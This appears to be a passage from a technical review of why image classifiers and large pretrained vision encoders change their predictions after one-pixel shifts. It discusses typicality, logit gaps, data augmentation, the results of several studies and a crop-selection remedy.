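A close-up with a dog's face in the centre has near-duplicates among the training images and scores high, while a photograph of the same dog at a distance, among several other objects, scores low.

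They then measured sensitivity to a one-pixel shift under the crop protocol. For the most typical images, both the flip rate and the mean absolute change were close to zero. For the least typical images, the flip rate approached 30%, about the same as for images shrunk and placed in a frame. The curves for the three networks were similar. The networks with Zhang's blur filter were less sensitive overall but showed the same dependence on typicality.

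Most of the sensitivity to crop shifts therefore comes from a minority of photographs. The average flip rates of 5% to 14% in the earlier crop tests combine photographs whose predictions almost never flip with others whose predictions flip almost a third of the time. The problem would be rare on close-ups of single objects and common on cluttered scenes.

The features come from ResNet50, one of the networks under test. They also predicted the failures of VGG16 and InceptionResNetV2, with similar curves, which is evidence that the result is not circular.

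It is unclear whether typicality measures framing. An image can have distant neighbours because the object is small or near the edge, but also because the object is an unusual colour, the light is poor, or the label is wrong. ResNet50's features respond to all of these, and global pooling discards much of the information about the object's position. The only evidence that low typicality means unusual framing is a few example pictures. Azulay and Weiss had the bounding boxes, so they could have tested the role of photographers directly by sorting the same crops by object size and position. The experiment does support the more general claim that networks are stable on pictures that resemble their training data.

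### Small gaps between the top two classes

There is another reason why atypical images might flip more often. The gap between their two highest logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, may be small. Typical images probably have large gaps. In ResNet50, the gap between classes c and d is

gap(x) = (w_c − w_d)·φ(x) + b_c − b_d,

where w and b are the weights of the last layer. Training pushes this gap up for the training images. If φ(x) is almost proportional to the feature lists of ten training images from class c, and about as long, the gap for x will tend to be large as well. High typicality would then go with stable predictions even if the network were no more invariant to shifts of typical images than of others.

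Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove an inequality that makes this exact. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the picture changes. If the prediction flips, then

gap(x) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

For class d to overtake class c, d's logit must gain on c's by at least the gap between them. The difference between two entries of a vector is at most √2 times its Euclidean norm, so a shift that changes the logits by Δ can flip the label only if the gap is at most √2·‖Δ‖. For example, if a shift lowers the top logit by 0.4, raises the runner-up's by 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged, √2·‖Δ‖ is 0.8. An image with a gap of 0.5 then flips, while an image with a gap of 5 keeps its label, although the shift changed both images' logits equally.

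The inequality holds for any change to a picture, including a shift, but the experiments tested only six other changes: a two-degree rotation, noise, blur, JPEG compression, and small increases in brightness and contrast. For those changes, how far the logits moved was almost unrelated to the gap in convolutional networks (a rank correlation of −0.02), and the images whose predictions flipped mostly had small gaps. One might reasonably expect something similar for one-pixel shifts, but their effect may differ because aliasing depends on the fine detail in a picture.

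Azulay and Weiss reported the mean absolute change partly to rule out near-ties, and it addresses part of the objection. The probabilities for atypical images changed a good deal, so their flips can't all be trivial.

The low values for typical images are harder to interpret because the softmax function compresses changes near 100%. The table shows a two-class case in which a shift always reduces the gap between the logits by 1.

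| Top-class probability before the shift | After the shift | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 points |
| 95.0% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 60.0% | 35.6% | 24.4 points |

The logits change by the same amount in every row, but the probability changes more than 100 times as much in the last row as in the first. We would therefore expect a confident network to have a mean absolute change in probability near zero for typical images, whether or not it has learned to ignore shifts of those images. Plotting the change in the logits against typicality would help distinguish the effect of confidence from learned insensitivity to shifts, but the paper has no such plot.

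Azulay and Weiss come closest to addressing the objection in an appendix, where they sort 1,000 centre-cropped images by the network's confidence, the probability it gives its top class. They expected confidence to matter because an image with many similar neighbours should get a confident prediction. Low confidence predicted high sensitivity, including in networks other than the one used to measure confidence, but the effect seemed weaker than that of typicality.

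If near-ties were the whole explanation, confidence should predict flips at least as well as typicality does, so the weaker effect of confidence is evidence for their view, though not strong evidence. They compare the two curves by eye, and one network's confidence is only a rough guide to the gap between the top two classes in another. Even within one network, a top probability of 40% doesn't determine the gap, since the runner-up could have 39% or the remaining 60% could be spread thinly over 999 classes. A better test would check whether atypical images flip more often than typical ones with the same gap in the same network.

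A change that doesn't move the image, such as a slight increase in brightness, would be another useful control. If the rate of changed predictions rose just as steeply for atypical images under that control, the typicality curve would reflect general uncertainty about unfamiliar images and have little to do with translation.

Shifman and Weiss provide some indirect evidence from ResNet-50 on 1,000 validation images. After a random one-pixel crop shift, the predicted class stayed the same 94.5% of the time, but the nearest neighbour in feature space stayed the same only 76.0% of the time. The features of many images evidently move without changing the label, as they would if large gaps kept the label from changing. But the nearest neighbour can change after a negligible movement, so the difference between the two figures overstates how much the features move.

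One-pixel flips are concentrated among images unlike the training set, but the experiment doesn't establish that the network is less invariant for those images. I would therefore keep the finding and drop that part of the interpretation.

### Whether object position can explain one-pixel sensitivity

Photographer's bias covers both position and size, and position is the less likely cause of one-pixel flips. A random 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel picture puts the object at any of 33 positions in each direction, which is enough to cover every alignment between the object and the grid of retained samples when the total stride is 32. Even if every photographer centred the dog, the training crops would still include dogs one pixel apart at every alignment. A shortage of dogs near the edge of the frame therefore can't explain why a prediction changes when a dog near the middle moves by one pixel.

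A shortage of off-centre objects in training images can explain failures under larger translations. Szabó and Horváth (2021) found in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* that accuracy drops significantly as an object approaches the border of the image. They attribute this to the surplus of centred objects in training and the way networks treat borders.

Size is different because the usual crops can enlarge an object but can't make it smaller than it is in the whole photograph. A crop that covers 8% of the photograph's area and then fills the network's input enlarges the object by a factor of about 3.5. Cropping therefore can't imitate pictures shrunk to 100 pixels, and only photographs that already show small objects can prepare a network for them.

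Fatima and colleagues compared how an object's size and position affect accuracy. They cut out the object's bounding box, resized it to a square and pasted it into the centre or top right corner of a 224-pixel picture. They used either the original background, with the gap inpainted, or a random background from another picture. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.1% of ordinary validation images correctly.

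| Side of the object | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

With the object on its own background, moving it to the corner lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Halving its side from 112 to 56 pixels in the centre lowered accuracy by 27 points. The squares distort long or tall objects, and the table reports accuracy, not flips, but size clearly had the larger effect. The networks also seem to rely heavily on the background once the object is small, since they were only 8.7% correct at 56 pixels on a random background.

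Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, tested the bias explanation by changing the training data of object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. They retrained three detectors on DOTA, a collection of 2,806 large aerial images with 188,282 labelled objects, in which objects have no usual position in the frame. They compared these with detectors trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

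They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and ranks correct boxes above wrong ones. Each image could stay in place or move by one pixel horizontally, vertically or both. They used a greedy search to choose the position of each image that most raised the score over the whole test set, and a second search to choose the position that most lowered it. The difference between the best and worst scores measures sensitivity to one-pixel shifts. The table gives this difference, counting a box as correct when it overlaps the true box by at least half.

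| Detector | Difference on COCO | Difference on DOTA |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| CenterNet | 8.1 | 5.8 |

All three detectors were at least somewhat more stable on the aerial images, and CenterNet was clearly more stable. But most of the sensitivity remained, and Manfredi and Wang concluded that photographer's bias does not seem to be a major factor.

The two datasets differ in much besides framing, including the number of categories and how crowded the pictures are, so small differences between the columns mean little. If the detectors started from weights trained on ImageNet, as is common, they inherited some of that dataset's bias. A one-pixel shift can also change which cell of a detector's output grid is responsible for an object, a source of sensitivity that classifiers lack.

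DOTA also does little to test bias in object size. Its images are taken from high above, so all the cars in a picture are at nearly the same distance from the camera and appear at similar sizes. In an ordinary street photograph, the distances can vary tenfold. Like the argument from random crops, the result is evidence against regular object positions being the main cause of one-pixel sensitivity, but it doesn't show how much unfamiliar sizes contribute.

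## Whether training on shifted images teaches invariance

Random crops place objects at many positions during ImageNet training, but the trained networks can still change their predictions when an image shifts by one pixel. Researchers disagree about what training on shifted images achieves. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that data augmentation increased invariance more than any architectural feature he varied. Azulay and Weiss concluded that augmentation makes a network invariant only for images similar to its training images. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, found that convolutional networks trained with one-pixel shifts kept their accuracy under eight-pixel shifts.

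These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern three different questions:

- Does the network keep its answer for its training images, at the shifts used in training?
- Does it keep its answer for new images of the same kind, such as the test images of the same dataset?
- Does it keep its answer for any pattern, including patterns unlike everything in the training set?

A network that correctly labels every shifted copy of a training image can't change its prediction across those shifts. Azulay and Weiss's explanation starts from such a network, one with zero training error. They didn't measure flips on training images, so we don't know how close their ImageNet networks came to zero error. If some training error remains, predictions may flip on training images too.

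### Shifted digits and five small architectures

Kauderer-Abrams placed the handwritten digits of MNIST in a black frame of 40 by 40 pixels and trained small convolutional networks on two sets of 50,000 images each. One set held centred digits. For the other, he took 12,500 of these digits and placed each at four random positions, one to ten pixels from the centre along each axis.

He measured sensitivity on the output scores. For a digit x and a shift T,

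d(T) = ‖z(T(x)) − z(x)‖ / m,

where z is the list of scores and m is the median distance between the score lists of digits from different classes. A value of 0 means that the output stayed the same, and a value of 1 means that it moved as far as the typical distance between two classes. Kauderer-Abrams computed d for every shift of up to 10 pixels in each direction, averaged it over many digits, and plotted the result as a map. Because d uses scores and not probabilities, it doesn't have the problem that the softmax function hides changes in confident predictions.

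Five networks, with one or two convolutional layers and up to two pooling layers, all reached 98% to 99% accuracy. Every network trained on shifted digits was much less sensitive than every network trained on centred ones, even when the first had one convolutional layer and no pooling and the second had two of each. Greater depth reduced sensitivity only in the networks trained on shifted digits. In a second experiment with four convolutional layers, networks with filters 5 pixels wide were less sensitive than those with filters 3 pixels wide, but the training set again had a larger effect.

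Kauderer-Abrams concluded that architecture plays a secondary role, but his networks all ended in the same way, which probably accounts for much of the result. Each network passed its feature maps to a fully connected layer of 100 units, which has a separate weight for every position. The networks without pooling didn't subsample at all, so aliasing can't explain their sensitivity. Their feature maps moved with the digit, except near the border, but the fully connected layer had been trained only on centred digits. Training on shifted digits corrected this. None of the five networks had global average pooling, the architectural choice that does most to remove dependence on position.

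### Shifted training images against a blur

Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment with circular shifts is closer to the one-pixel problem, because the sensitivity it measures comes from subsampling. He trained his 13-layer VGG with and without random shifts, and with and without blur filters of up to seven weights. The table gives the results for no blur and for the strongest blur.

| Training images | Blur | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, random shift | Consistency |
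|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | None | 91.6% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| Shifted | None | 93.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Unshifted | Seven weights | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| Shifted | Seven weights | 93.2% | 93.2% | 98.8% |

The plain network classified the same image differently at two random positions in 11.9% of pairs. Training on shifted images removed 71% of these disagreements. The blur removed 84% without any training on shifted images, and the two methods together removed 90%.

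Higher accuracy explains only part of the drop in disagreement. In the plain network, the disagreement rate was 0.94 times the error rate on randomly shifted images. Training on shifted images reduced this ratio to 0.55, and the blur alone reduced it to 0.27. The pattern was similar in a 40-layer DenseNet with only two subsampling steps. Its consistency rose from 94.8% to 97.7% with shifted training images and to 98.8% with the strongest blur. Adding shifted images to that blur raised consistency by only another 0.1 percentage points.

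In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) found an effect of about the same size in other architectures. With circular shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, training on shifted images raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 90.9% to 97.8% and that of a ResNet-50 from 89.0% to 97.6%. For new images of the same kind, such training therefore removes most of the sensitivity but doesn't make the network invariant.

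The second row of Zhang's table also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of flips. The network trained on shifted images was about as accurate on shifted images as on unshifted ones, but it still gave different answers for the two images in 3.4% of pairs.

### Whether training rewards invariance

The remaining sensitivity may be because, as Zhang remarks, a network has no explicit incentive to learn shift invariance. When he let training adjust the blur weights, they moved away from their starting values, even though those values were equally accurate and more stable. Zhang compares this to a fully connected network, which could learn the weights of a convolution but doesn't in practice. The experiment illustrates this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the drops in consistency were small and he gives only one figure for each filter.

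Training on shifted images gives the network an incentive to be invariant, and it raised consistency by 8.5 points in Zhang's table. But the incentive is not explicit, because the loss scores each shifted copy separately and never compares the outputs for two copies. The incentive also fades as the network becomes confident.

Training on shifted images does little to equalize a network's outputs across shifts once the network classifies those images confidently. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, if p is 99.9% at one position and 99.0% at the next, the losses are 0.001 and 0.010, so making the outputs equal would barely reduce the loss. But the gap between the two classes' logits is 6.9 at one position and 4.6 at the other. On a new image for which the network is less certain, a change of 2.3 in this gap could easily flip the prediction.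 A network can therefore fit its training images almost perfectly at every shift and still have outputs that vary enough to flip predictions on harder images.

### Whether each image needs 2,025 copies

In their 2018 preprint, Azulay and Weiss attributed the failure of augmentation to the number of shifted copies it would require. With a total stride of about 45, an image can have 45² = 2,025 different alignments with the grid of positions that the network keeps, so they concluded that a system would need 2,025 shifted copies of each training image to learn complete invariance to translation. The number would grow exponentially if rotations and changes of size were included. The 2019 journal version drops this count from its section on learning and relies on the argument about training loss instead.

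At first sight, the arithmetic fits the failures on ImageNet. A common recipe, which Chaman and Dokmanić followed, goes through the training set 90 times. With a new random crop each time, the network receives at most 90 versions of each image, about 4% of 2,025. For networks with a total stride of 32, it would be 9% of 1,024.

The flaw is that the argument treats every image as a separate lesson, whereas all images share the same weights. Consider a one-dimensional layer with filter weights a, b and c and a stride of 2, centred on the even positions, followed by a sum over all the outputs. The layer multiplies a value at an even position by b. A value at an odd position falls within two neighbouring windows, which multiply it by a and by c. If E is the sum of the signal's values at even positions and O is the sum at odd positions, the output is

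b·E + (a + c)·O.

Moving the signal by one position swaps E and O, so the output changes by

(b − a − c)·(O − E).

Suppose training includes one signal at both positions, with E different from O, and makes the two outputs equal. The weights must then satisfy b = a + c, as ¼, ½ and ¼ do, so the output is the same at both positions for every signal, including signals that never appeared in training.

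In two dimensions with a total stride of s, the same reasoning gives s² − 1 conditions on the weights for each pooled output. For a stride of 45, there are 2,024 conditions, but any training image can help impose any of them. Cropping each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images 90 times produces 108 million crops, or about 53,000 for each of the 2,025 alignments if the crops are spread evenly.

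The derivation is exact only for a linear network. A ReLU sets some units to zero, and which ones depends on the image. Training on an image constrains only the units it activates, and a very different image may activate others. Training can therefore make a network invariant to shifts of patterns that activate combinations of units seen in training, and leave it sensitive to shifts of other patterns. This matches the partial invariance described in the journal version, and it doesn't require counting the copies of each image.

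The count also fails to predict the measured results. Chaman and Dokmanić's ResNet-18 halves its feature maps three times on CIFAR-10, which gives a total stride of 8 and 64 alignments. They trained it for 250 passes through the training set. If the random shifts covered the alignments evenly, each image appeared at each alignment about four times, more than the argument requires. Consistency on test images was still 97.8%, not 100%. Conversely, Kauderer-Abrams showed his networks each digit at only four of several hundred possible positions, yet their sensitivity fell sharply.

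### Positions left out of training

Gunasekar tested whether networks generalise to shifts they haven't trained on. Gunasekar placed each 32 by 32 CIFAR image in the middle of a 48 by 48 frame filled with the training set's average colour, then enlarged the frame to 224 by 224 pixels for the network. During training, random crops moved the picture by at most 4 pixels in each direction. The test covered shifts of up to 8 pixels, for a total of 289 positions (17 by 17).

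This design keeps the whole picture in the frame, with the same size and surroundings in training and testing. It therefore avoids the objection to Azulay and Weiss's framed photographs, which differed from the training images in more than position.

Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 was 90.9% accurate at the centre and 81.8% at the worst position. Part of this drop came from batch normalization, which rescales features with averages collected during training. Gunasekar suggests that these averages no longer fit once the images move. A version that computed the averages from each image alone was between 88.0% and 91.5% accurate. After training with random crops and horizontal mirroring, the same version stayed between 95.6% and 96.0% at all 289 positions. Crops of at most 1 pixel, which place the image at only 9 positions, were almost as good, an effect Gunasekar calls "meta generalization".

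The result is also hard to reconcile with the counting argument. One CIFAR pixel corresponds to 4.67 pixels of the enlarged input, and Gunasekar's ResNet-18 has a total stride of 16 because its first layer has a stride of 1 instead of 2. By these figures, each of the 289 test positions has a different alignment with the final grid. A network trained at 9 of these alignments was about equally accurate at the other 280.

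But these average accuracies don't show that individual predictions stayed the same. By the limits derived earlier, accuracies of 95.96% and 95.63% at two positions are compatible with any flip rate from 0.3% to 8.4%. Zhang's network, which had even accuracy across positions but 3.4% disagreement, shows that the difference between accuracy and consistency matters in practice. Gunasekar chose to measure accuracy, arguing that performance on typical images usually matters more than strict invariance on all inputs. A network that learned a separate cat detector for every position would be inefficient, but it would pass this test, and Gunasekar doesn't count that as a failure.

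Enlarging a 48-pixel frame to 224 pixels probably also makes the task easier, because the enlarged image has little fine detail for the early subsampling steps to alias. The basic training recipe combined crops with mirroring, and Gunasekar didn't test mirroring alone, so some of the gain may come from it. A recipe with many other alterations but no shifts also made convolutional networks robust to shifts on CIFAR-10, but the effect didn't hold across datasets, and Gunasekar warns that it may be spurious.

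Architecture mattered more here than in Kauderer-Abrams's experiment. Gunasekar also trained CaiT, a vision transformer, and ResMLP, which uses fully connected layers in place of convolutions. Without augmentation, they lost 30% to 50% in accuracy at the worst positions, compared with about 10% for the convolutional network. With heavy augmentation, which altered images at random, erased patches and blended pairs of images, CaiT reached 97.3% accuracy on centred CIFAR-10 images, close to the ResNet-18's 97.7%, and stayed accurate on shifted images. ResMLP reached 96.0% and began to lose accuracy when the horizontal and vertical shifts added up to more than 10 to 12 pixels.

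On TinyImageNet, with 64-pixel pictures in a 96-pixel frame and training crops that shifted the picture by at most 4 pixels in each direction, the convolutional networks stayed accurate for shifts of 16 pixels in each direction. CaiT stayed accurate up to a combined horizontal and vertical shift of 20 pixels and ResMLP up to 14, compared with a maximum of 8 in training. This difference is expected from the architectures. Convolution already guarantees that shifts by multiples of the stride do no harm away from the border, so a convolutional network only has to learn to handle the shifts in between. ResMLP has to learn much more about position from the data. Gunasekar used only small datasets, partly because very large ones might make networks robust without help from the architecture.

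### Patterns unlike the training images

Azulay and Weiss tested whether learned invariance carries over to other kinds of images by training three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained one without augmentation, one on images shrunk by random amounts and placed at random positions on a black background, and one on images enlarged by random amounts and cropped. For each network they plotted accuracy, along with the flip rate and the mean absolute change after a one-pixel shift.

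Augmentation helped mainly within the range of transformations the network had trained on. Azulay and Weiss saw no evidence that a network learned translation invariance in general from shifted copies of its training images.

This seems to contradict Gunasekar's results, but Gunasekar kept the size of the picture constant and tested new positions. Azulay and Weiss changed the size, so a network trained only on enlarged pictures was tested on small ones with unfamiliar detail. The results are compatible if learned invariance extends to new positions of familiar patterns but not to unfamiliar patterns. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since networks trained with black strips at the border did much worse with mirrored ones. Azulay and Weiss varied size and position together in training, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. Training one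 network on many sizes without shifts, and another on the same sizes with shifts, would separate the two effects.

Chaman and Dokmanić tested networks on unfamiliar patterns by turning the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. They compared the ResNet-18 trained on shifted images with one that had a five-weight blur and no shifted training images. They also tested their own subsampling method, which follows the shift by keeping whichever set of positions has the largest sum of squared values. This method makes the network exactly invariant to circular shifts even before training.

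| Network | Consistency, upright | Consistency, upside down | Accuracy, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shifted images | 97.8% | 84.9% | 45.0% |
| Five-weight blur | 98.2% | 89.2% | 46.2% |
| Positions that follow the shift | 100% | 100% | 44.8% |

Chaman and Dokmanić read the drop in agreement from 97.8% to 84.9% as confirmation that augmentation teaches invariance only for familiar images. The blurred network gives reason to doubt this, because its stability didn't come from training on shifted images, yet it declined by nearly as large a factor. Its disagreements rose about sixfold, from 1.8% to 10.8%, while those of the network trained on shifted images rose about sevenfold, from 2.2% to 15.1%.

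Uncertainty is a likely common cause, since both networks mislabelled more than half of the upside-down pictures, and for many of these the top two classes were probably nearly tied. The typicality experiment on ImageNet has the same weakness. Chaman and Dokmanić also don't report the upside-down consistency of a plain network trained without shifts. If it were 60%, most of the benefit of augmentation would have carried over to the upside-down pictures, and if it were 84%, almost none would have.

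Erasing square patches from the test images gave a similar result. As the patches grew, consistency fell steadily for both the network trained on shifted images and the network with blurring. It stayed at 100% for the network whose sampling positions follow the shift.

Azulay and Weiss warned that guaranteeing invariance for every pattern might reduce accuracy on datasets with photographer's bias. On upright CIFAR-10 images it made little difference. After training on shifted images, the plain ResNet-18 was 94.3% accurate, and a version that combined the exactly invariant sampling with a three-weight blur was 94.6% accurate. For ResNet-50, the plain network was 94.8% accurate and the invariant one 94.4%. Chaman and Dokmanić attributed these differences to training noise. A network can therefore stay partly sensitive to shifts without losing accuracy on test images of the same kind, which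 fits Zhang's view that ordinary training provides little incentive to remove the remaining sensitivity.

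## One-pixel tests on large pretrained models

The experiments so far used training sets ranging from 50,000 small pictures to the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Many image systems now build on encoders, networks that produce feature vectors, which were trained on a hundred to more than a thousand times as many pictures. Some researchers expected the extra data to make these networks invariant to translation.

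Gunasekar raised the idea in passing while explaining the choice of small datasets, writing that in very large datasets "accuracy/robustness might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors". None of Gunasekar's experiments tested this. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. In a passage that Shifman and Weiss quote, Radford and colleagues argued that large-scale pretraining for no particular task, combined with tests that give a model few or no examples, "promotes the development of more robust systems". They meant robustness in general rather than robustness to shifts.

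Many of the largest encoders are vision transformers, which have less translation invariance built in than convolutional networks and so would have to learn more of it from data. As *Alias-Free ViT* points out, cutting a picture into patches and converting each patch to a vector is the same as a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. With patches 14 pixels wide, only one shift in 196 moves whole patches onto whole patches. Even after such a shift, the internal values change, because a standard transformer adds to each patch's vector another vector that depends on the patch's position in the picture.

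### One thousand photographs and every one-pixel move

Shifman and Weiss tested the scale hypothesis on two large encoders. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on 2 billion captioned pictures. DINOv2, from Meta, was trained on pictures without labels. Shifman and Weiss describe its training set as billions of images, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, put it at 142 million. For comparison, Shifman and Weiss included a ResNet50, a plain vision transformer, and a small and a large ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional design), all trained on ImageNet with labels. They also tested AFC, the alias-free network by Michaeli and colleagues, which is invariant to circular shifts by design.

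They drew 1,000 validation photographs at random from those whose object lies inside every 224-pixel crop of the 256-pixel picture, so a shift can't cut off part of the object. These crops share only the central 192 by 192 pixels, so the objects are somewhat smaller than usual for ImageNet. The smaller objects probably have little effect on the label flips, since the ResNet50 flipped on 5.5% of images under a random one-pixel shift, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured for the PyTorch version.

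For each photograph, Shifman and Weiss compared the centre crop with crops up to 1, 3, 5 or 9 pixels away. They checked whether the label changed, and whether the nearest neighbour in feature space changed among the 1,300 images of the same class. The table gives the share of photographs for which each of these changed under one-pixel shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift |
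|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 76.3% | – | – | 29.0% | 62.8% |
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 16.9% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

Shifman and Weiss state in their abstract that a one-pixel translation can significantly change the predicted representation for "approximately 40% of the test images" in state-of-the-art models. This figure comes from the last column (43.0% for OpenCLIP and 37.6% for DINOv2). These are the percentages of photographs for which at least one of the eight one-pixel moves changes which image of the same class is nearest. They do not measure wrong labels or the effect of a typical shift. A random one-pixel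 shift changes DINOv2's label for 2.4% of the photographs.

Failures cluster on particular photographs. If the random shift is equally likely to be any of the eight moves, an unstable DINOv2 label changes in about three of the eight directions on average. If failures were independent and occurred at the same average rate, they would affect about 18% of the photographs instead of 6.6%.

Larger random shifts change surprisingly few additional labels. DINOv2's rate rises from 2.4% for one pixel to 4.1% for shifts of up to nine pixels, and OpenCLIP's from 5.6% to 9.5%. For both models, the one-pixel rate is more than half the nine-pixel rate, even though a one-pixel shift hardly changes the content of the picture. The worst-case rates grow much faster because the worst shift is chosen from 360 possible shifts of up to nine pixels. For DINOv2, the worst of these changes the label of 15.8% of photographs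 and the nearest neighbour of 73.1%.

### Whether a changed neighbour is a failure

The retrieval test searches only within the correct class, so a new nearest neighbour always belongs to that class. In one example in Shifman and Weiss's appendix, a photograph of a baby with a lens cap, the nearest neighbour alternates among four training images over 1,024 crops. Shifman and Weiss use this example to show that the features are unstable, but also that they are meaningful, because the retrieved images resemble the query. Any of the four would probably satisfy someone searching a photo collection.

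A short calculation shows how little movement a swap can require. Let u be the feature vector of the photograph, scaled to length 1, and let a and b be the vectors of the two most similar images, also of length 1. The network retrieves a as long as u·a exceeds u·b. If the shift changes u to u + v, b can overtake a only if

‖v‖ ≥ (u·a − u·b) / ‖a − b‖.

Suppose the similarities are 0.820 and 0.815 and the distance between a and b is 0.7. A change of about 0.007 in the right direction, less than 1% of the length of u, is then enough to change the nearest neighbour. The 40% figure counts both such near-ties and cases where the features moved a long way. The figure also depends on the images. On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest neighbour for 25.1% of images instead of 37.6%.

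The relevant figure depends on the use. For automatic photo labeling, it is the rate of label flips under a random shift, which is 2% to 6% for the large encoders and the networks trained on ImageNet. The worst-case label figure matters when a user must guarantee that no small shift changes the label, or expects an adversary to choose the crop. The retrieval figures matter when the identity of the top match has consequences, such as when a program looks up a product and returns its price, because one of two nearly identical matches can be right and the other wrong.

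Neither measure is a direct test for systems that pass the features to another trained network. Liu and colleagues propose one that needs no collection of images. They compute the feature vectors for all altered versions of a picture and find the smallest ball that contains them. The radius is 0 if the vectors coincide and 1 if they spread evenly over the sphere. Among the altered pictures, classification accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the radius helps predict how much performance on a later task will drop. They tested CLIP and DINOv2 on nine alterations, including blur, JPEG compression and brightness changes, but not on translation.

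*What DINO saw* (2026) tests a simple classifier that labels each region of a picture from DINOv2's features. The researchers shifted the picture circularly, extracted the features, moved them back and applied the classifier. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.762 to 0.760. They infer that the classifier had learned to ignore whatever information about position the features contain, and they expect trouble mainly where little training data is available. The result doesn't settle how one-pixel shifts affect this task, because features can be moved back exactly only by whole patches, and a shift by whole patches leaves the contents of every patch unchanged. The average score can also hide changes in individual regions.

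### Whether scale helped

DINOv2 and the large ConvNeXt have almost the same accuracy, although DINOv2 was trained on about a hundred times as many images. The ConvNeXt was slightly more stable in every column of the table, but with 1,000 photographs the margin of sampling error is about 1.5 points for the worst-case label rates and 3 points for the retrieval rates, so the two are best treated as equally stable. The extra training images gave DINOv2 no visible advantage in stability over a good convolutional network trained on ImageNet alone.

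OpenCLIP had the largest training set and the highest label flip rates. Part of the reason may be how Shifman and Weiss assigned its labels. They used a linear classifier for most networks, but for OpenCLIP they took a vote among the nearest neighbours, which change easily. OpenCLIP also had the lowest accuracy in the table. In the retrieval columns, where all networks were tested the same way, it was more stable than ResNet50 and about as stable as the small ConvNeXt.

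The results contradict the strong hypothesis that enough data makes a network invariant, but they leave open whether more data helps. The plain vision transformer changed its nearest neighbour on 62.8% of photographs under the worst shift, compared with 37.6% for DINOv2, but the two differ in training method as well as in the amount of data. A fair test would train one architecture with one recipe on datasets of increasing size and measure the flips each time. The two ConvNeXt networks come close to such a test for network size. The large one flipped about half as often as the small one, and its error rate was about a quarter lower.

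### Why AFC changes its answer on crop shifts

AFC's guarantee covers circular shifts. Take four pixels, a b c d, from a longer row in which the next pixel is e. A circular shift by one pixel gives b c d a, and a crop shift gives b c d e. Since AFC's output is the same for a b c d and b c d a, the crop shift changes its output exactly as much as replacing a with e in b c d a would. Sampling theory does not guarantee a stable output when new content enters the image, however small its area. In an image 224 pixels wide, a horizontal one-pixel crop shift replaces one column, or 0.4% of the pixels.

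That replacement changed AFC's nearest neighbour for 10.2% of the photographs under the worst shift (the abstract gives the failure rate as 11%). The label changed for 2.7%.

AFC is a modified small ConvNeXt, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much of the sensitivity comes from aliasing and how much from content at the edge. At one pixel, AFC removed about three-quarters of both the label changes and the neighbour changes seen in the small ConvNeXt. For the worst shift of up to nine pixels, which can replace 8% of the picture, it removed only half of the label changes and 43% of the neighbour changes. Missing content matters more as the shift grows, which supports the earlier explanation for the remaining disagreements in Zhang's crop test.

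A weakness of the comparison is that AFC's accuracy was 74.9% on the 1,000 photographs, while Shifman and Weiss cite a published figure of 82.1% on the full validation set. Sampling error can't explain a gap of seven points, so the version they tested may differ from the published one. But less accurate networks normally flip more often, so the lower accuracy is unlikely to be the reason for AFC's stability.

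### Choosing the crop by a fixed score

Shifman and Weiss propose Robust Inference by Crop Selection, a remedy that requires no retraining. The method computes a score for every possible smaller crop of the picture. It keeps the crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours, ignores those at the edge, and passes the highest-scoring one to the network. If the picture moves by a pixel, the same crop is usually still inside it, one place over. Its pixels and score are unchanged, so the network receives an identical input. The score only has to lead to the same choice both times, even if the chosen crop misses the object.

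One of the two scores multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after division by a constant. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which has a positive centre and a negative ring around it and responds to blobs of a certain size.

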